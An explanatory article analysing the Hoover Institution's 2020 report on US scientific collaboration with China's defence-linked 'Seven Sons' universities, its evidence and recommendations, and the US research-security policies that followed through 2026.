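# "Global Engagement: Rethinking Risk in the Research Enterprise": the Hoover Institution's 2020 report on research with China

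## What is this report, and what dangers does it describe?

*Global Engagement: Rethinking Risk in the Research Enterprise* is a report on scientific collaboration between the United States and China. The Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University, released it on 30 July 2020. Glenn Tiffert, a historian of modern China and then a visiting fellow at Hoover, edited it. Tiffert and two co-authors argue that American universities and government laboratories have worked with Chinese institutions tied to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, without properly checking whom those partners serve. This account relies on the publisher's summary, interviews with the authors and press coverage.

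The report has two chapters. Tiffert wrote the first with Jeffrey Stoff, a Chinese-language linguist who was then an analyst at the US Department of Defense. It surveys more than 250 research collaborations between Americans and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven Chinese universities that have long-standing ties to the defence sector and are run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Tiffert wrote the second with Kevin Gamache, the chief research security officer of the Texas A&M University System. It explains how a university should manage foreign partnerships, using an approach borrowed from operational security (OPSEC), a method for finding what an adversary could exploit and protecting it in order of risk. H.R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, contributed a foreword, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Glenn Tiffert on the Manipulation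 of Academia by Foreign Governments*.

Larry Diamond, a scholar of democracy and senior fellow at Hoover, wrote the introduction and chaired China's Global Sharp Power, the project that produced the report. "Sharp power" means influence through manipulation, censorship or covert pressure, unlike "soft power", which works through attraction. The project's political brief was to track Beijing's efforts to subvert open societies and to control how the world talks about China. An earlier Hoover report, *China's Influence and American Interests* (2019), had advised political, academic and media organisations on protecting themselves from influence operations. The 2020 report's origins in this project help to explain why a study of mostly technical papers also contains a good deal about democratic values and human rights.

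### The summer of 2020

The report came out during one of the worst periods in US-China relations for decades. Two months earlier, on 29 May, Trump's (2020) *Proclamation 10043* had suspended the entry of Chinese students and researchers above undergraduate level who had studied, worked or done research at a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or who received funding from one. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking civilian and military science and industry so that each can use the other's work. The proclamation defines it more narrowly, as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology for military ends, which leaves out the policy's large domestic side. The proclamation names no institutions, so the Secretary of State decides who falls under it, and it exempts fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. By autumn 2020 the State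 Department had revoked about 1,000 visas, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm's site. The Biden administration kept enforcing the proclamation.

A visa rule does nothing about a paper that two teams write together without leaving their own countries. Tiffert and Stoff evidently saw this. They warned that China would probably try to get round the ban by moving collaboration online or to third countries, or by using people from institutions that the ban did not catch, as reported in NTD's *Report Finds 250 US Collaborations with Chinese Military-Tied Researchers* (2020). (NTD is a broadcaster that practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement outlawed in China, founded in New York. Its framing is hostile to Beijing, but its article quotes the report at length.)

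In January 2020 federal agents arrested Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, on a charge of making a false statement about ties to a Chinese university and a Chinese recruitment scheme. A court later convicted him. The Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor and Two Chinese Nationals Charged in Three Separate China Related Cases* (2020) also covered a PLA lieutenant who had allegedly posed as an ordinary student at Boston University, and a cancer researcher accused of trying to smuggle 21 vials of biological material out of Boston. The department announced four more cases in July in *Researchers Charged with Visa Fraud After Lying About Their Work* (2020), but has since added a note that the government dismissed all the charges in the indictment.

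Then, on 21 July, Washington told China to close its consulate in Houston, saying the aim was "to protect American intellectual property" and Americans' private information. The Associated Press noted in *U.S. orders China to close its consulate in Houston* (2020) that the first statement did not explain why the US had picked Houston. Deputy Secretary of State Stephen Biegun later tied the decision partly to the theft of research from American universities for China's military, in remarks carried by WRAL's *US move to shut China's Houston consulate draws questions about political motives* (2020). Benarrous, Handley and Ramirez (2020) reported that the consulate had closed by the end of that week and that Beijing ordered the US consulate in Chengdu to shut in return. Hoover held its launch event six days after the Houston deadline, with opening remarks by Rob Portman, a Republican senator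 from Ohio.

Tiffert and Stoff wrote mainly about work that Americans did openly, under their own names, with civilian universities, whereas these prosecutions were all for alleged lies or smuggling. The cases also involved different institutions. Lieber's partner, Wuhan University of Technology, is not one of the Seven Sons, and the researchers in the visa cases allegedly belonged to the PLA itself, through its academies and hospitals.

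### The rule the authors were challenging

That work was generally lawful because of a Cold War directive. On 21 September 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It doesn't cover proprietary work or industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must use classification, and the funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before it makes the award. Nobody may restrict how unclassified, federally funded fundamental research is done or reported,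 "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The directive was a deliberate response to a problem much like the one that worried Hoover. Its drafters accepted that Eastern Bloc intelligence services had made university research a target, though a small one. They also had a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University, which concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had played only a minor part. The White House (1985) said the policy addressed a fear that controls on sensitive technology would stifle the free exchange of science. Later administrations kept the policy. A Defense Department memo reported by the Federation of American Scientists repeated that classification was the only appropriate way to restrict such work and that the department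 would place no other restrictions on it.

So ordinarily no federal rule stopped an American engineer with a Pentagon grant for unclassified research from writing a paper with a colleague at one of the Seven Sons. The main statutory exception is export control. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. Stoff said in an interview with Barboza (2022), *Jeff Stoff & Glenn Tiffert on Why the U.S. Needs to Do Its Homework*, that if a Chinese institute is on the list, an American institution has to avoid the business or get approval. If it is not, he said, most institutions will not look into the partner, because nothing obliges them to. Even for a listed institute, the licence requirement applies only to exports of controlled goods, software and technology, and normally does not cover results that scientists intend to publish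 openly.

Stoff came to the subject while working in government, examining what informal, unclassified collaboration with China meant for national and economic security. Stoff told Barboza that the Defense Department turned out to be funding unclassified research by Americans who were also collaborating with institutions in China's military-industrial base. Stoff began to look more systematically, "and the more I dug, the more I found." Tiffert had meanwhile been documenting how Beijing filters the historical record and pressures foreign academics. A mutual acquaintance introduced them, and the survey of the Seven Sons followed.

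Tiffert and Stoff conclude that partnerships with these universities are contrary to the national interest, "even if the relevant research is unclassified, considered basic or fundamental", and even if it ends up in open journals. This goes directly against the reasoning of NSDD-189, the 1985 directive, which sorts research by its content, because they want the identity of the partner to count as well.

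Global Engagement says, in a passage that NTD quotes, that collaboration lets PLA-linked institutions "harvest" American research "at its source". If the results are going to appear in a journal anyway, the PLA can read them there, so the harm has to come from something a co-author gets and a reader does not. That presumably means early results, working methods, training and know-how that never makes it into a paper. The idea is plausible, as anyone who has tried to reproduce an experiment from its published description will recognise. But how much a partner gains this way will vary greatly between projects, and a co-authored paper does not record it.

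Defenders of openness answer that the policy has served the United States well. *The Precarious Balance Between Research Openness and Security*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says that limits on unclassified research, or on whom scientists may work with, would break sharply with 40 years of practice. It asks for a careful look at what openness has brought the country before anyone changes the policy. But Tiffert told Barboza that the report was calling for smarter decisions, not "decoupling."

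### Six risks

The Hoover Institution's announcement lists six risks in one sentence each, without examples. Records from federal agencies and the authors' later work give a better idea of how each risk operates. Some involve conduct that already broke a rule in 2020, while others, which NSDD-189 does not address, can arise even when everyone on the American side has followed the rules.

Failure to disclose foreign posts, projects and funding is the best documented of these dangers. A funding agency that does not know about a second job or grant may pay for work that someone else is already funding, or support a scientist who has promised the same months to another employer. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, count 273 cases in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, contacted a scientist's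 institution between 2018 and June 2026. NIH found undisclosed affiliations in 238 of them and undisclosed grant support in 197, and China was the country of concern in the vast majority. Only three of the cases had led to convictions, including Lieber's. NIH already had some reason to pursue these cases, so they do not show how common the problem is among scientists in general. The agency's page *About Foreign Interference* describes the overwhelming majority of its researchers as honest.

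A second, commercial risk is that a Chinese enterprise exploits intellectual property from US taxpayer-funded research, in breach of the grant or the university's terms. This would usually happen through a patent or a company in China that the American university does not know about. Valdez and colleagues found an undisclosed patent, equity stake or other significant financial interest in 54 of the 273 cases, but their figures do not show how many of those interests drew on NIH-funded work.

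Hoover also warns of transfers of research to China by "scholars who were selected by the PRC government". The phrase most naturally suggests talent programmes, which are state-backed schemes that recruit scientists working abroad, sometimes while they keep their foreign posts. But the announcement does not use that term, and its wording could equally cover students and visiting scholars sent abroad by the state. The Lieber case shows what a talent contract can contain. According to the Department of Justice, Wuhan University of Technology agreed to pay Lieber $50,000 a month under the Thousand Talents Plan, plus living expenses, and awarded more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return Lieber was to work for the university for at least nine months a year, train its students and young teachers, and apply for patents and publish articles in its name. The department says that such programmes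 reward people for stealing proprietary information, but the terms it describes pay for a scientist's time and the credit for what the scientist produces. Prosecutors charged Lieber with lying about the programme, not with joining it.

The fourth item is improper Chinese influence over the evaluation of American grants. Agencies ask outside scientists to review applications, which describe unpublished ideas in detail, so a disloyal reviewer could leak an application or bias the decision. NIH describes a reviewer who sent confidential applications to scientists in China after signing a promise not to share them. Concern in Congress about reviewers led to funding for an inspection, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Acted To Protect Confidential Information Handled by Peer Reviewers*. The NIH example shows that leaks happen, but not that anyone in China changed who got a grant.

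The first chapter centres on the risk that research will be diverted to weapons, which can happen without anyone breaking an agreement or hiding a payment. An American group might work with a Chinese group on control systems or materials, for example. If the Chinese group, or another at the same institution, also works for the PLA, the method can pass from the joint project to the military one, and American officials have no say over that. NTD quotes the warning in *Global Engagement* that such diversions "could erode or eliminate U.S. military superiority", with lethal consequences in a war. Later slides from the Hoover Institution, *Understanding Research Security & Integrity Risks Concerning the PRC*, give examples of worrying work, including academic collaborations on using AI to guide hypersonic vehicles as they enter the atmosphere and to detect submarines in the South China Sea. The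 military interest of such topics is clear, but it is much harder to establish that a particular joint paper improved a particular weapon.

Last, research may feed applications that violate ethical standards or democratic values, such as mass surveillance of Chinese citizens. It can reach the police in the same way that weapons-related research reaches the military. *Eyes Wide Open*, a later report by Stoff and Tiffert, examines this risk more fully at the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation. The institute's foreign collaborations have produced research on identifying people from a distance by their gait or irises, even at night or behind a mask. Tiffert told Barboza that the Chinese state uses the same technologies to repress dissent. He thinks the risk extends even to neuroscience projects that seem unrelated to surveillance, because the partner's staff may carry techniques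 from one field to another.

Stoff went further in the same interview, saying, "There's no safe zone in China." Even if a thorough check finds nothing troubling about a partner in a critical technology, Stoff argued, the Communist Party can still direct the research to military or surveillance use. Taken strictly, this would make vetting almost pointless, since no partner could pass. Tiffert's position is easier to act on. Tiffert said universities want a fixed list of what they may and may not do, but should instead think like investors in emerging markets, who expect some risk everywhere, try to judge how much there is in each case, and reassess when conditions change.

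## What did the survey of joint papers find, and what does it prove?

Tiffert and Stoff collected 254 scientific and engineering papers that researchers in the United States had written with colleagues at the Seven Sons. The papers were published in English or Chinese between 1 January 2013 and 31 March 2019. NTD reported that they came from a Chinese state-backed database. Searching in Chinese strengthened the survey, because a Chinese scientist's biography or funding code may reveal military work that never appears in English.

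But 254 papers cannot be all of this joint work. In *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, a paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, Murphy (2024) used the Web of Science database to study the seven universities' English-language papers in science and engineering from 2013 to 2022. At least a tenth of each university's papers had a foreign co-author, rising to almost a quarter at two of them, and the United States was the most common partner country. Beihang University produced more than 35,000 papers whose authors all worked at Beihang, so its papers with foreign co-authors must number in the thousands. Those with American co-authors probably outnumber Hoover's total for all seven universities. The survey can therefore show that certain kinds of collaboration took place, but not how common they were.

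### The seven universities

The Seven Sons are Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology in Beijing; Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University in Harbin; Nanjing University of Science and Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics in Nanjing; and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. They also teach civilian subjects, including social sciences. But all seven describe their core mission as supporting China's defence research and industry and promoting military-civil fusion, according to *Hoover Institution Identifies 7 Chinese Universities Linked to China's Defence-Industrial Base*, a digest of Tiffert and Stoff's findings by the Indian think tank CCAS.

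Murphy traces the industry ministry's control of the Seven Sons to the Soviet model that China borrowed after 1949, under which the ministries of agriculture, health and finance each had their own colleges. A defence science commission took charge of the original seven in 1961, two of which later left the group and were replaced. In 1999 the central government told most universities to stop reporting to ministries other than the Ministry of Education, but the Seven Sons were among the exceptions, and in 2008 they passed to the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

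Researchers disagree about who is in charge of the seven universities. The ministry oversees telecommunications, software, electronics and the defence industry. One of its agencies, SASTIND (the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense), describes supplying the army as its top priority. *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* (Probasco and Toney, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that SASTIND administers the seven. Murphy checked Chinese primary sources and found only one that agreed; all the others named the ministry. One deputy minister oversees SASTIND, and another handles relations with universities.

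Murphy's reading looks better supported, and it makes the military connection a little less direct. But the Seven Sons are still not ordinary universities. The ministry funds them and has a large say in who becomes president or party secretary. In 2016 SASTIND announced that it concentrates its higher-education support on these seven, which it called "military engineering universities", though Murphy could not establish what the support consists of. A disproportionate number of their graduates work for defence contractors.

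### What the papers showed

On the American side, Tiffert and Stoff counted 115 universities and government laboratories. Researchers at several of the Energy Department's national laboratories had published with six of the seven Chinese universities. The department runs both nuclear weapons laboratories and civilian science laboratories, so that figure alone does not show how sensitive the work was. NTD adds that some students at the Seven Sons claimed in their dissertations to have received support from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

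Harbin Institute of Technology was the most frequent partner, with 106 of the papers and co-authors at 63 American institutions, according to *Report Sheds Light On China's Usage Of Military-Linked Researchers* (2020), a reworded repost of a Wall Street Journal article. The Harbin papers ranged from net-zero-energy buildings, a mostly civilian subject, to transport automation and lithium-ion batteries, which have possible military uses. Most engineering faculties work on topics like these.

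More troubling, several of the Chinese co-authors appeared to have worked on classified defence projects, judging by strings of X's in project titles or funding codes, which presumably replaced something too sensitive to print. CCAS gives the example of a "Panoramic View XXXXX System Preliminary Research Project" under the PLA's General Armament Department, which oversaw weapons development. Other co-authors mentioned projects for the PLA's General Staff Headquarters or for the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. One claimed to sit on the General Armament Department's expert group on stealth technology. The Hoover Institution also reported that some had connections to Huawei, the telecommunications company.

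Other co-authors were connected to the military only through their departments. CCAS lists departments that had partnerships with the PLA Rocket Force, which manages China's nuclear missiles, and with state companies that make missiles, aircraft and warships. This is weaker evidence of military work than a role advising on stealth technology, because a chemist whose department has a contract with a missile company may have nothing to do with missiles. The published accounts mention "several" or "some" co-authors with classified work, so the 254 papers should not be taken as 254 collaborations with weapons scientists.

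Tiffert and Stoff also found signs of concealment. Some co-authors gave their affiliation in English as a "state key laboratory" when the laboratory's Chinese name meant "national defense key laboratory". An American who read only the English would have had no reason to suspect a military connection. Other co-authors had left defence work out of their CVs or posted no CV.

The translation hid an important link to defence, but the individual scientist may not have been responsible. California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* describes a later study of 45 official Chinese defence laboratories, almost all of which had dropped "defense" or "national defense" from their official English names. A scientist who uses an institution's official English name is following normal practice. But whoever chose the name, an American university that checks partners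 only in English will still miss the link.

A second case involved a paper with authors from Northwestern Polytechnical University, an American university and the engineering college of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an. This force carries out domestic security and surveillance. The college later merged with one of the force's command units in Xinjiang, and according to CCAS, the merger "may implicate it" in the mass detention of Muslims there. Tiffert and Stoff could find no biographical information about the college's author and questioned how well the American university could have vetted this person.

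The paper named the police college, so the American authors could see that it was involved, but they could not have known about a merger that had not yet happened. The "may" also matters, because a later merger does not show that the college took part in the detentions or that this research contributed to them. The paper does show that an American university co-authored research with a police force that helps keep an authoritarian government in power, and many universities would want to know that before agreeing to a project.

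### From contact to harm

Tiffert and Stoff draw a much larger conclusion from these cases. In a passage that Taiwan News quotes, they write that the cases "establish" that American scholars and institutions "have been contributing directly to the PRC's military modernization".

The argument is roughly that an American who writes a paper with a Chinese scientist has helped the PLA if that scientist, or the scientist's department, also works for the PLA. The papers and biographies are good evidence of the contact and the military ties. But the conclusion also requires that something passed from the joint project to the military one, and a list of authors cannot show that. EurAsian Times' *Top US Scientists Assisting China With Classified Defense Research Including Stealth Technology?* noted that *Global Engagement* did not say whether any of the joint studies related directly to weapons development,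 and this kind of evidence could not establish that they did.

A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Skills and ideas from a civilian project make a department more capable, and if the department also designs weapons, that work will probably benefit to some extent. Joint patents are one route. Murphy cites a 2022 study by Wang and Zhang which found that joint patents between the Seven Sons and the defence industry had risen steadily, especially since 2010. If Tiffert and Stoff had traced one of those patents back to a paper with American co-authors, they would have had far better evidence than a shared byline.

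The modest version is too broad because it applies to everything. If it is harmful to make one of these universities any better at engineering, then a paper on energy-saving buildings is harmful too. Tiffert and Stoff seem willing to accept this, since they object even to unclassified, openly published work and say that any collaboration with the seven universities serves military-civil fusion.

Whether a collaboration is against the national interest depends on what both the United States and China gain from it, and the survey could not measure either country's gains. Murphy's colleagues in China said that Chinese partners often provide labour and expensive equipment for projects that American scientists devise and lead. This evidence is anecdotal, but publication data cannot disprove it, because a list of authors does not show who led the work or who learned more from it. Tiffert and Stoff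 assume that the benefit went mainly to China when they write of it "harvesting" American research.

*Global Engagement* did not claim that the American researchers had broken the law. Most of the seven universities were not yet on the Commerce Department's Entity List, the government's own warning, when the papers were published. Four were on it when the report appeared, and John Pomfret, a journalist quoted by EurAsian Times, objected that American universities still let their scientists work with them. The department had added two of the four, the Harbin universities, only on 5 June 2020, eight weeks before the report and more than a year after the last paper in the survey. In its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused both of acquiring or trying to acquire American items for PLA programmes,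 and Harbin Institute of Technology of seeking American technology for missiles.

The other three, Beijing Institute of Technology and the two Nanjing universities, were added to the list on 18 December 2020, less than five months after the report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Entry* (2020) gives the same reason, concerning items for the PLA. In 2024 Murphy described all seven as listed.

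Five of the seven universities were not on the Entity List during the survey period. An American who looked up Harbin Institute of Technology before writing any of those 106 papers would not have found it there. This supports Tiffert and Stoff's argument that universities should look beyond the list, since the U.S. government later decided that these universities were buying for the PLA. It is also harder to accuse individual scientists of ignoring a warning. However, the listings are evidence about procurement, and neither notice lists joint research papers as a reason.

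### Later counts of joint papers

Murphy found that joint papers between the Seven Sons and American institutions rose steadily for six years and then began to fall in 2019, with the steepest drops at Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical. Hoover's survey therefore covers the years of growth and stops at about the peak. The decline began before both the report and the visa ban of May 2020, so neither can have started it. Murphy calls the cause "unclear" and did not examine whether American work with other Chinese universities also fell, so the figures do not show that Americans were avoiding these seven in particular.

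The Georgetown study shows the scale of joint work by one especially sensitive group, the Defense Department's own researchers. Probasco and Toney collected 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021, about 6,200 a year on average, with at least one author at a Defense Department laboratory, hospital or school, or at a research centre affiliated with the department. Researchers at the Seven Sons appeared on fewer than 25 of these papers in any year. Researchers from China as a whole appeared on 245 in 2019, falling to 219 in 2021.

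Some of the papers with the Seven Sons were about cancer therapies, the solar wind or protecting the Earth from asteroids, and a few had dozens of authors from several countries. Others were about underwater acoustics, sensor jamming, drones, swarms and facial recognition. Probasco and Toney did not try to work out which side had gained more. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the second group, and striking that people affiliated with the US military were writing about jamming sensors with people at a Chinese defence university.

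Probasco and Toney also report a "precipitous drop" in these papers in 2019, which they associate with the COVID-19 pandemic and with political pressure over research security. The dates do not fit very well, because the pandemic reached the United States in 2020, and NSPM-33, the presidential memorandum on research security that they mention, came in January 2021. A defence act that Congress passed in August 2018, which they also cite, fits better, but many of the papers published in 2019 must have come from projects that began well before then. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that a joint paper appears some time after the decisions that shaped it, so co-authorship is only indirect evidence of what a government or funder did.

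The Georgetown figures should not reassure anyone who shares Stoff's original concern about university scientists whom the Defense Department funds. Probasco and Toney counted only authors affiliated with the department, because their database has limited information about funding. A professor with a Pentagon grant and a co-author at Beihang would not normally appear in their data. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a later investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, started from the funding instead and found the problem to be "pervasive". Probasco and Toney conclude that the risk from work with the Seven Sons "is diminishing rapidly", but they measured the number of papers, and one paper on sensor jamming could matter more than twenty on the solar wind.

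### Judging the university or the project

Murphy accepts that the Seven Sons carry a heightened risk but argues that universities should consider the particular project, people and field rather than impose a blanket ban. For example, Harbin Engineering University has ties to the Chinese navy and is the only one of the seven that publishes heavily in marine and ocean engineering, so a proposal from there on underwater vehicles calls for more suspicion than one on medical imaging. A ban would rule out both, and Murphy thinks it could needlessly cut American universities off from good research and talented people.

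The list of seven universities also leaves out many others with ties to defence research. More than 150 Chinese universities have received credentials for secret weapons research, according to Murphy, and SASTIND helps to run or fund dozens of universities besides the Seven Sons of National Defense. One of these is Central South University in Changsha. The later study of defence laboratories found that its State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy was among the most active partners of American researchers. Much of the secret work will never appear in a journal, so counting papers cannot show how much of it a university does.

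Murphy also worries about how general suspicion affects scientists in the United States, and cites a survey of US-based scientists of Chinese origin. Of those surveyed, 35% felt unwelcome in the country, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65% were worried about collaborating with China. Recruiting top international students had become harder than it was five years earlier, according to 86%. These answers cannot show how much any one policy or report contributed to the climate they describe, but they suggest that treating affiliation as grounds for suspicion does harm that Hoover's survey was not designed to measure.

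Project-by-project review is the more sensible approach, but it is difficult to do well. The Seven Sons publish most in electrical engineering, materials science, computing and applied physics, and in most of these fields the same result can be used in a factory or a missile. Reviewers also need to know who the partner really is, and the renamed laboratories and missing CVs that Tiffert and Stoff found would mislead them. An American university that wants to judge each project on its merits will need people who can read Chinese sources.

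## What did the report tell universities and funders to do, and what has been done?

*Global Engagement* addressed most of its recommendations to universities and laboratories. The Hoover Institution's announcement lists them. Before working with a Chinese partner, an institution should find out who the partner is and who is paying, and examine the terms closely. It should then require reports and review the project periodically. Specialists in both the country and the science should have a formal role in these decisions.

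Tiffert and his co-authors also wanted common ethical standards to keep partnerships from contributing to uses that violate democratic values or human rights. Such standards are easy enough to apply to a project with a police college, but much harder to apply to a general method for recognising images, because a contract with one partner does not control what other people do with the published paper.

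The report recommends that each institution create a programme to assess the risks of every foreign engagement, and an office to hold that programme accountable. Assessing every engagement would take a lot of work. About 30% of the papers that came out of NIH funding in 2017 had both American and foreign authors, according to a Science article excerpted in Brainard (2026), *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*. An office that reviewed all such work rigorously would spend much of its time on partners who raise no concerns, so it would have to check most of them quickly and review only a few thoroughly.

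The main request to government was for a sponsored, multi-agency body that would routinely share information and help institutions comply with the rules. *Global Engagement* also called for more research, including on whether American taxpayers were funding technology for China's strategic benefit. ASCE, a Texas A&M University System programme that helps universities counter foreign influence, carries a summary of the report that says "dueling narratives" had filled the gap left by a lack of data.

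### Borrowing a method from the military

In their second chapter, Tiffert and Gamache propose operations security (OPSEC) as the "governing standard" for foreign engagements. OPSEC aims to stop an adversary from working out sensitive plans from mostly unclassified evidence, such as a sudden change in travel bookings. The official account of the method, which the Reagan administration issued in 1988 as National Security Decision Directive 298, has five steps: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks and apply countermeasures.

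An invented example, not taken from the report, shows how this might work at a university. An American engineering group wants to write a paper with a Chinese university about batteries for very cold conditions. The group first decides what it needs to protect. The results don't need protection, because the group intends to publish them. But it does need to protect its unpublished technique for coating electrodes and a company's confidential designs, which it keeps on the same server as everything else.

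The university then asks who might want these things and could use them. A colleague who reads Chinese discovers that the partner's department also develops batteries for naval drones. Next, the university looks for ways the information could get out, and notices that a visiting student from China would have a desk in the laboratory and an account on the server. It weighs the likelihood of each loss against the harm, and finds that the company's designs are valuable but easy to protect. The coating technique is harder to protect, because the student would need to learn it to do the experiment.

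Finally, the university chooses its countermeasures. It moves the company's files to another server, and the American group offers to coat the electrodes itself and send finished cells to China. If the partner insists on learning the technique, the university must decide whether the project is still worth doing. It should reconsider the project if the partner takes on new military work.

The second chapter proposes building up such a programme with a maturity model, a scale of stages for judging how developed and consistent an organisation's procedures are. The best-known maturity model came from software engineering and has five levels. A university at the lowest level might discover the naval work only because one administrator happened to read Chinese. At a higher level, it would check all its partners in the same way, keep records and use them to improve the checks. But a maturity model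 mainly measures procedure, so a university could score well and still misjudge its partners.

OPSEC suits open research better than its origins suggest, because its designers were mostly concerned with unclassified information. It also makes a university consider what a co-author gets from the research that someone who only reads the published paper doesn't.

Military planners know what they are trying to hide, but scientists doing basic research often can't tell which of their ideas will matter, so they may struggle with the first step. Scientists also collaborate to share what they know, and an American group that sends finished cells but keeps its technique to itself will probably get less help from its partner. Separate servers and locked rooms would also do little to protect what is shared on a video call. Tiffert seems to recognise this in later slides for the Hoover Institution, writing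 that remote collaboration "moots physical controls".

The two chapters also don't fit together well. If every partnership with the Seven Sons is against the national interest, as Tiffert and Stoff conclude in the first, a university has no need to take a proposal from Harbin or Beihang through the five steps. The method is more useful for the many other partners a university hasn't yet decided about, though it can't settle the ethical question of whether to help a partner at all.

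### Disclosure rules and better data

Federal policy took a different approach from the report's. In January 2021, less than six months after the report, President Trump issued NSPM-33, a memorandum on research security. The timing is weak evidence that the report influenced the memorandum, because NIH had been pursuing undisclosed foreign support since 2018. In an interview with Huard and Szepanski (2026), *Are Research Security Policies in the U.S. Working?*, Stoff said that NSPM-33 mainly clarifies and standardises what scientists must disclose when they apply for federal grants. It does not restrict whom a university may work with, so an American could disclose a partnership with one of the Seven Sons and continue it.

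NSPM-33 does overlap with the second chapter in one respect, because it directs agencies to require a research security programme at any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. Since 2 December 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, has also required applicants to certify that their senior and key staff have completed research security training, according to a notice from NSF (2025). Participants in certain foreign talent programmes can no longer receive federal research money, but Stoff told Huard and Szepanski that there appeared to be little monitoring or enforcement.

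The rules have still been hard on scientists. At a Stanford panel in November 2024, published as the Hoover Institution's *Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship* (2024), the chemical engineer Zhenan Bao said that disclosure requirements kept changing and that colleagues feared prosecution if they forgot something. Peter Michelson, a physicist who leads an international space telescope collaboration, complained of "compliance fatigue". A review office of the kind Hoover recommended could take over some of this work or add more paperwork.

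SECURE, a $67 million NSF programme authorised by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, is the closest thing to the body the report wanted government to sponsor. Tiffert, who leads Stanford's participation, explained at the panel that the programme has two parts. One is a centre, led by the University of Washington, where universities and small businesses work out practices that suit them. The other, SECURE Analytics, collects data on where the risks in international research lie, down to the particular laboratory or field. It covers all countries, not only China.

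SECURE gives one of the report's authors a direct role in federal policy, but this does not show that the report led Congress to authorise SECURE. "Global Engagement" proposed a body made up of government agencies, whereas NSF gave the work to organisations outside government. Tiffert called that decision "extremely wise", partly because earlier policies had left so much mistrust among scientists, especially Asian Americans. He said policymakers had acted in a panic a few years before, without enough knowledge, and had "overcorrected and caused harm".

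Tiffert still disagreed with the scientists about NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that keeps fundamental research open. Michelson thought it very valuable and wanted no radical change. Bao liked having a clear rule and a decision tree to follow. Tiffert said he wanted to preserve the open space too, but that some foreign actors treat it as "a pantry they can raid". He argued that researchers should consider more than legality and take precautions voluntarily, or they would "invite heavy handed intervention". SECURE was supposed to give researchers the data to do that.

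### From disclosure to bans

The government intervened fairly soon. Section 1286 of a 2018 defence act had required the Defense Department to list foreign institutions that threaten the security of American research. The Seven Sons were prominent in early versions of the list, according to Kharon, a commercial-risk data firm, and in 2025 the department began adding Chinese civilian universities. Since fiscal year 2026 the department may not fund research collaborations with listed institutions, according to the July 2026 update from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

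In January 2026 Emil Michael, the Department of War's research chief, announced further measures in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. His memo bars the department from funding companies on its list of Chinese military companies and increases the number of security reviews, according to the American Institute of Physics' *DOD increases restrictions on fundamental research with foreign entities*. In March the department updated the criteria its staff use to review proposals. Some foreign collaborations and co-authorships can now affect a scientist's eligibility for funding, as Michigan State University warns its faculty in *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). Using co-authorship to decide who gets a grant puts much more weight on it than Tiffert and Stoff did when they used it to find links that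 deserved attention.

In August the department then ordered 30 universities to review their existing ties with listed institutions. It gave them two weeks to finish and to end any arrangements it considered a problem, or risk losing their funding. An official said that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30 (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). By then the list had 130 institutions, most of them Chinese. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Spreitzer said that the council had helped to develop the first list and that most of the council's members had since moved away from the institutions on it.

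In October the department said that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. They had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some were precautionary and involved partners that were not on the list. These figures show that the threat of losing money worked. But they don't include what the projects were about, so we can't tell from them how much risk the universities removed or how much good science they gave up.

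NSF has moved in the same direction. In 2024 it introduced a system for weighing the risks of individual proposals, and Rebecca Keiser, then its head of research security, said the country could not lead in science if it was "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis, 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*). But in July 2026 the agency announced that it would bar the use of its funds for any collaboration with institutions on 12 government lists. The policy would also bar senior staff on an NSF project from holding a post at a listed institution, or taking research support from one, during the award (Ohio State University, *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*). NSF planned to introduce the policy in fiscal year 2027, which began in October (AIP, 2026, *NSF to bar research collaborations with restricted foreign entities*).

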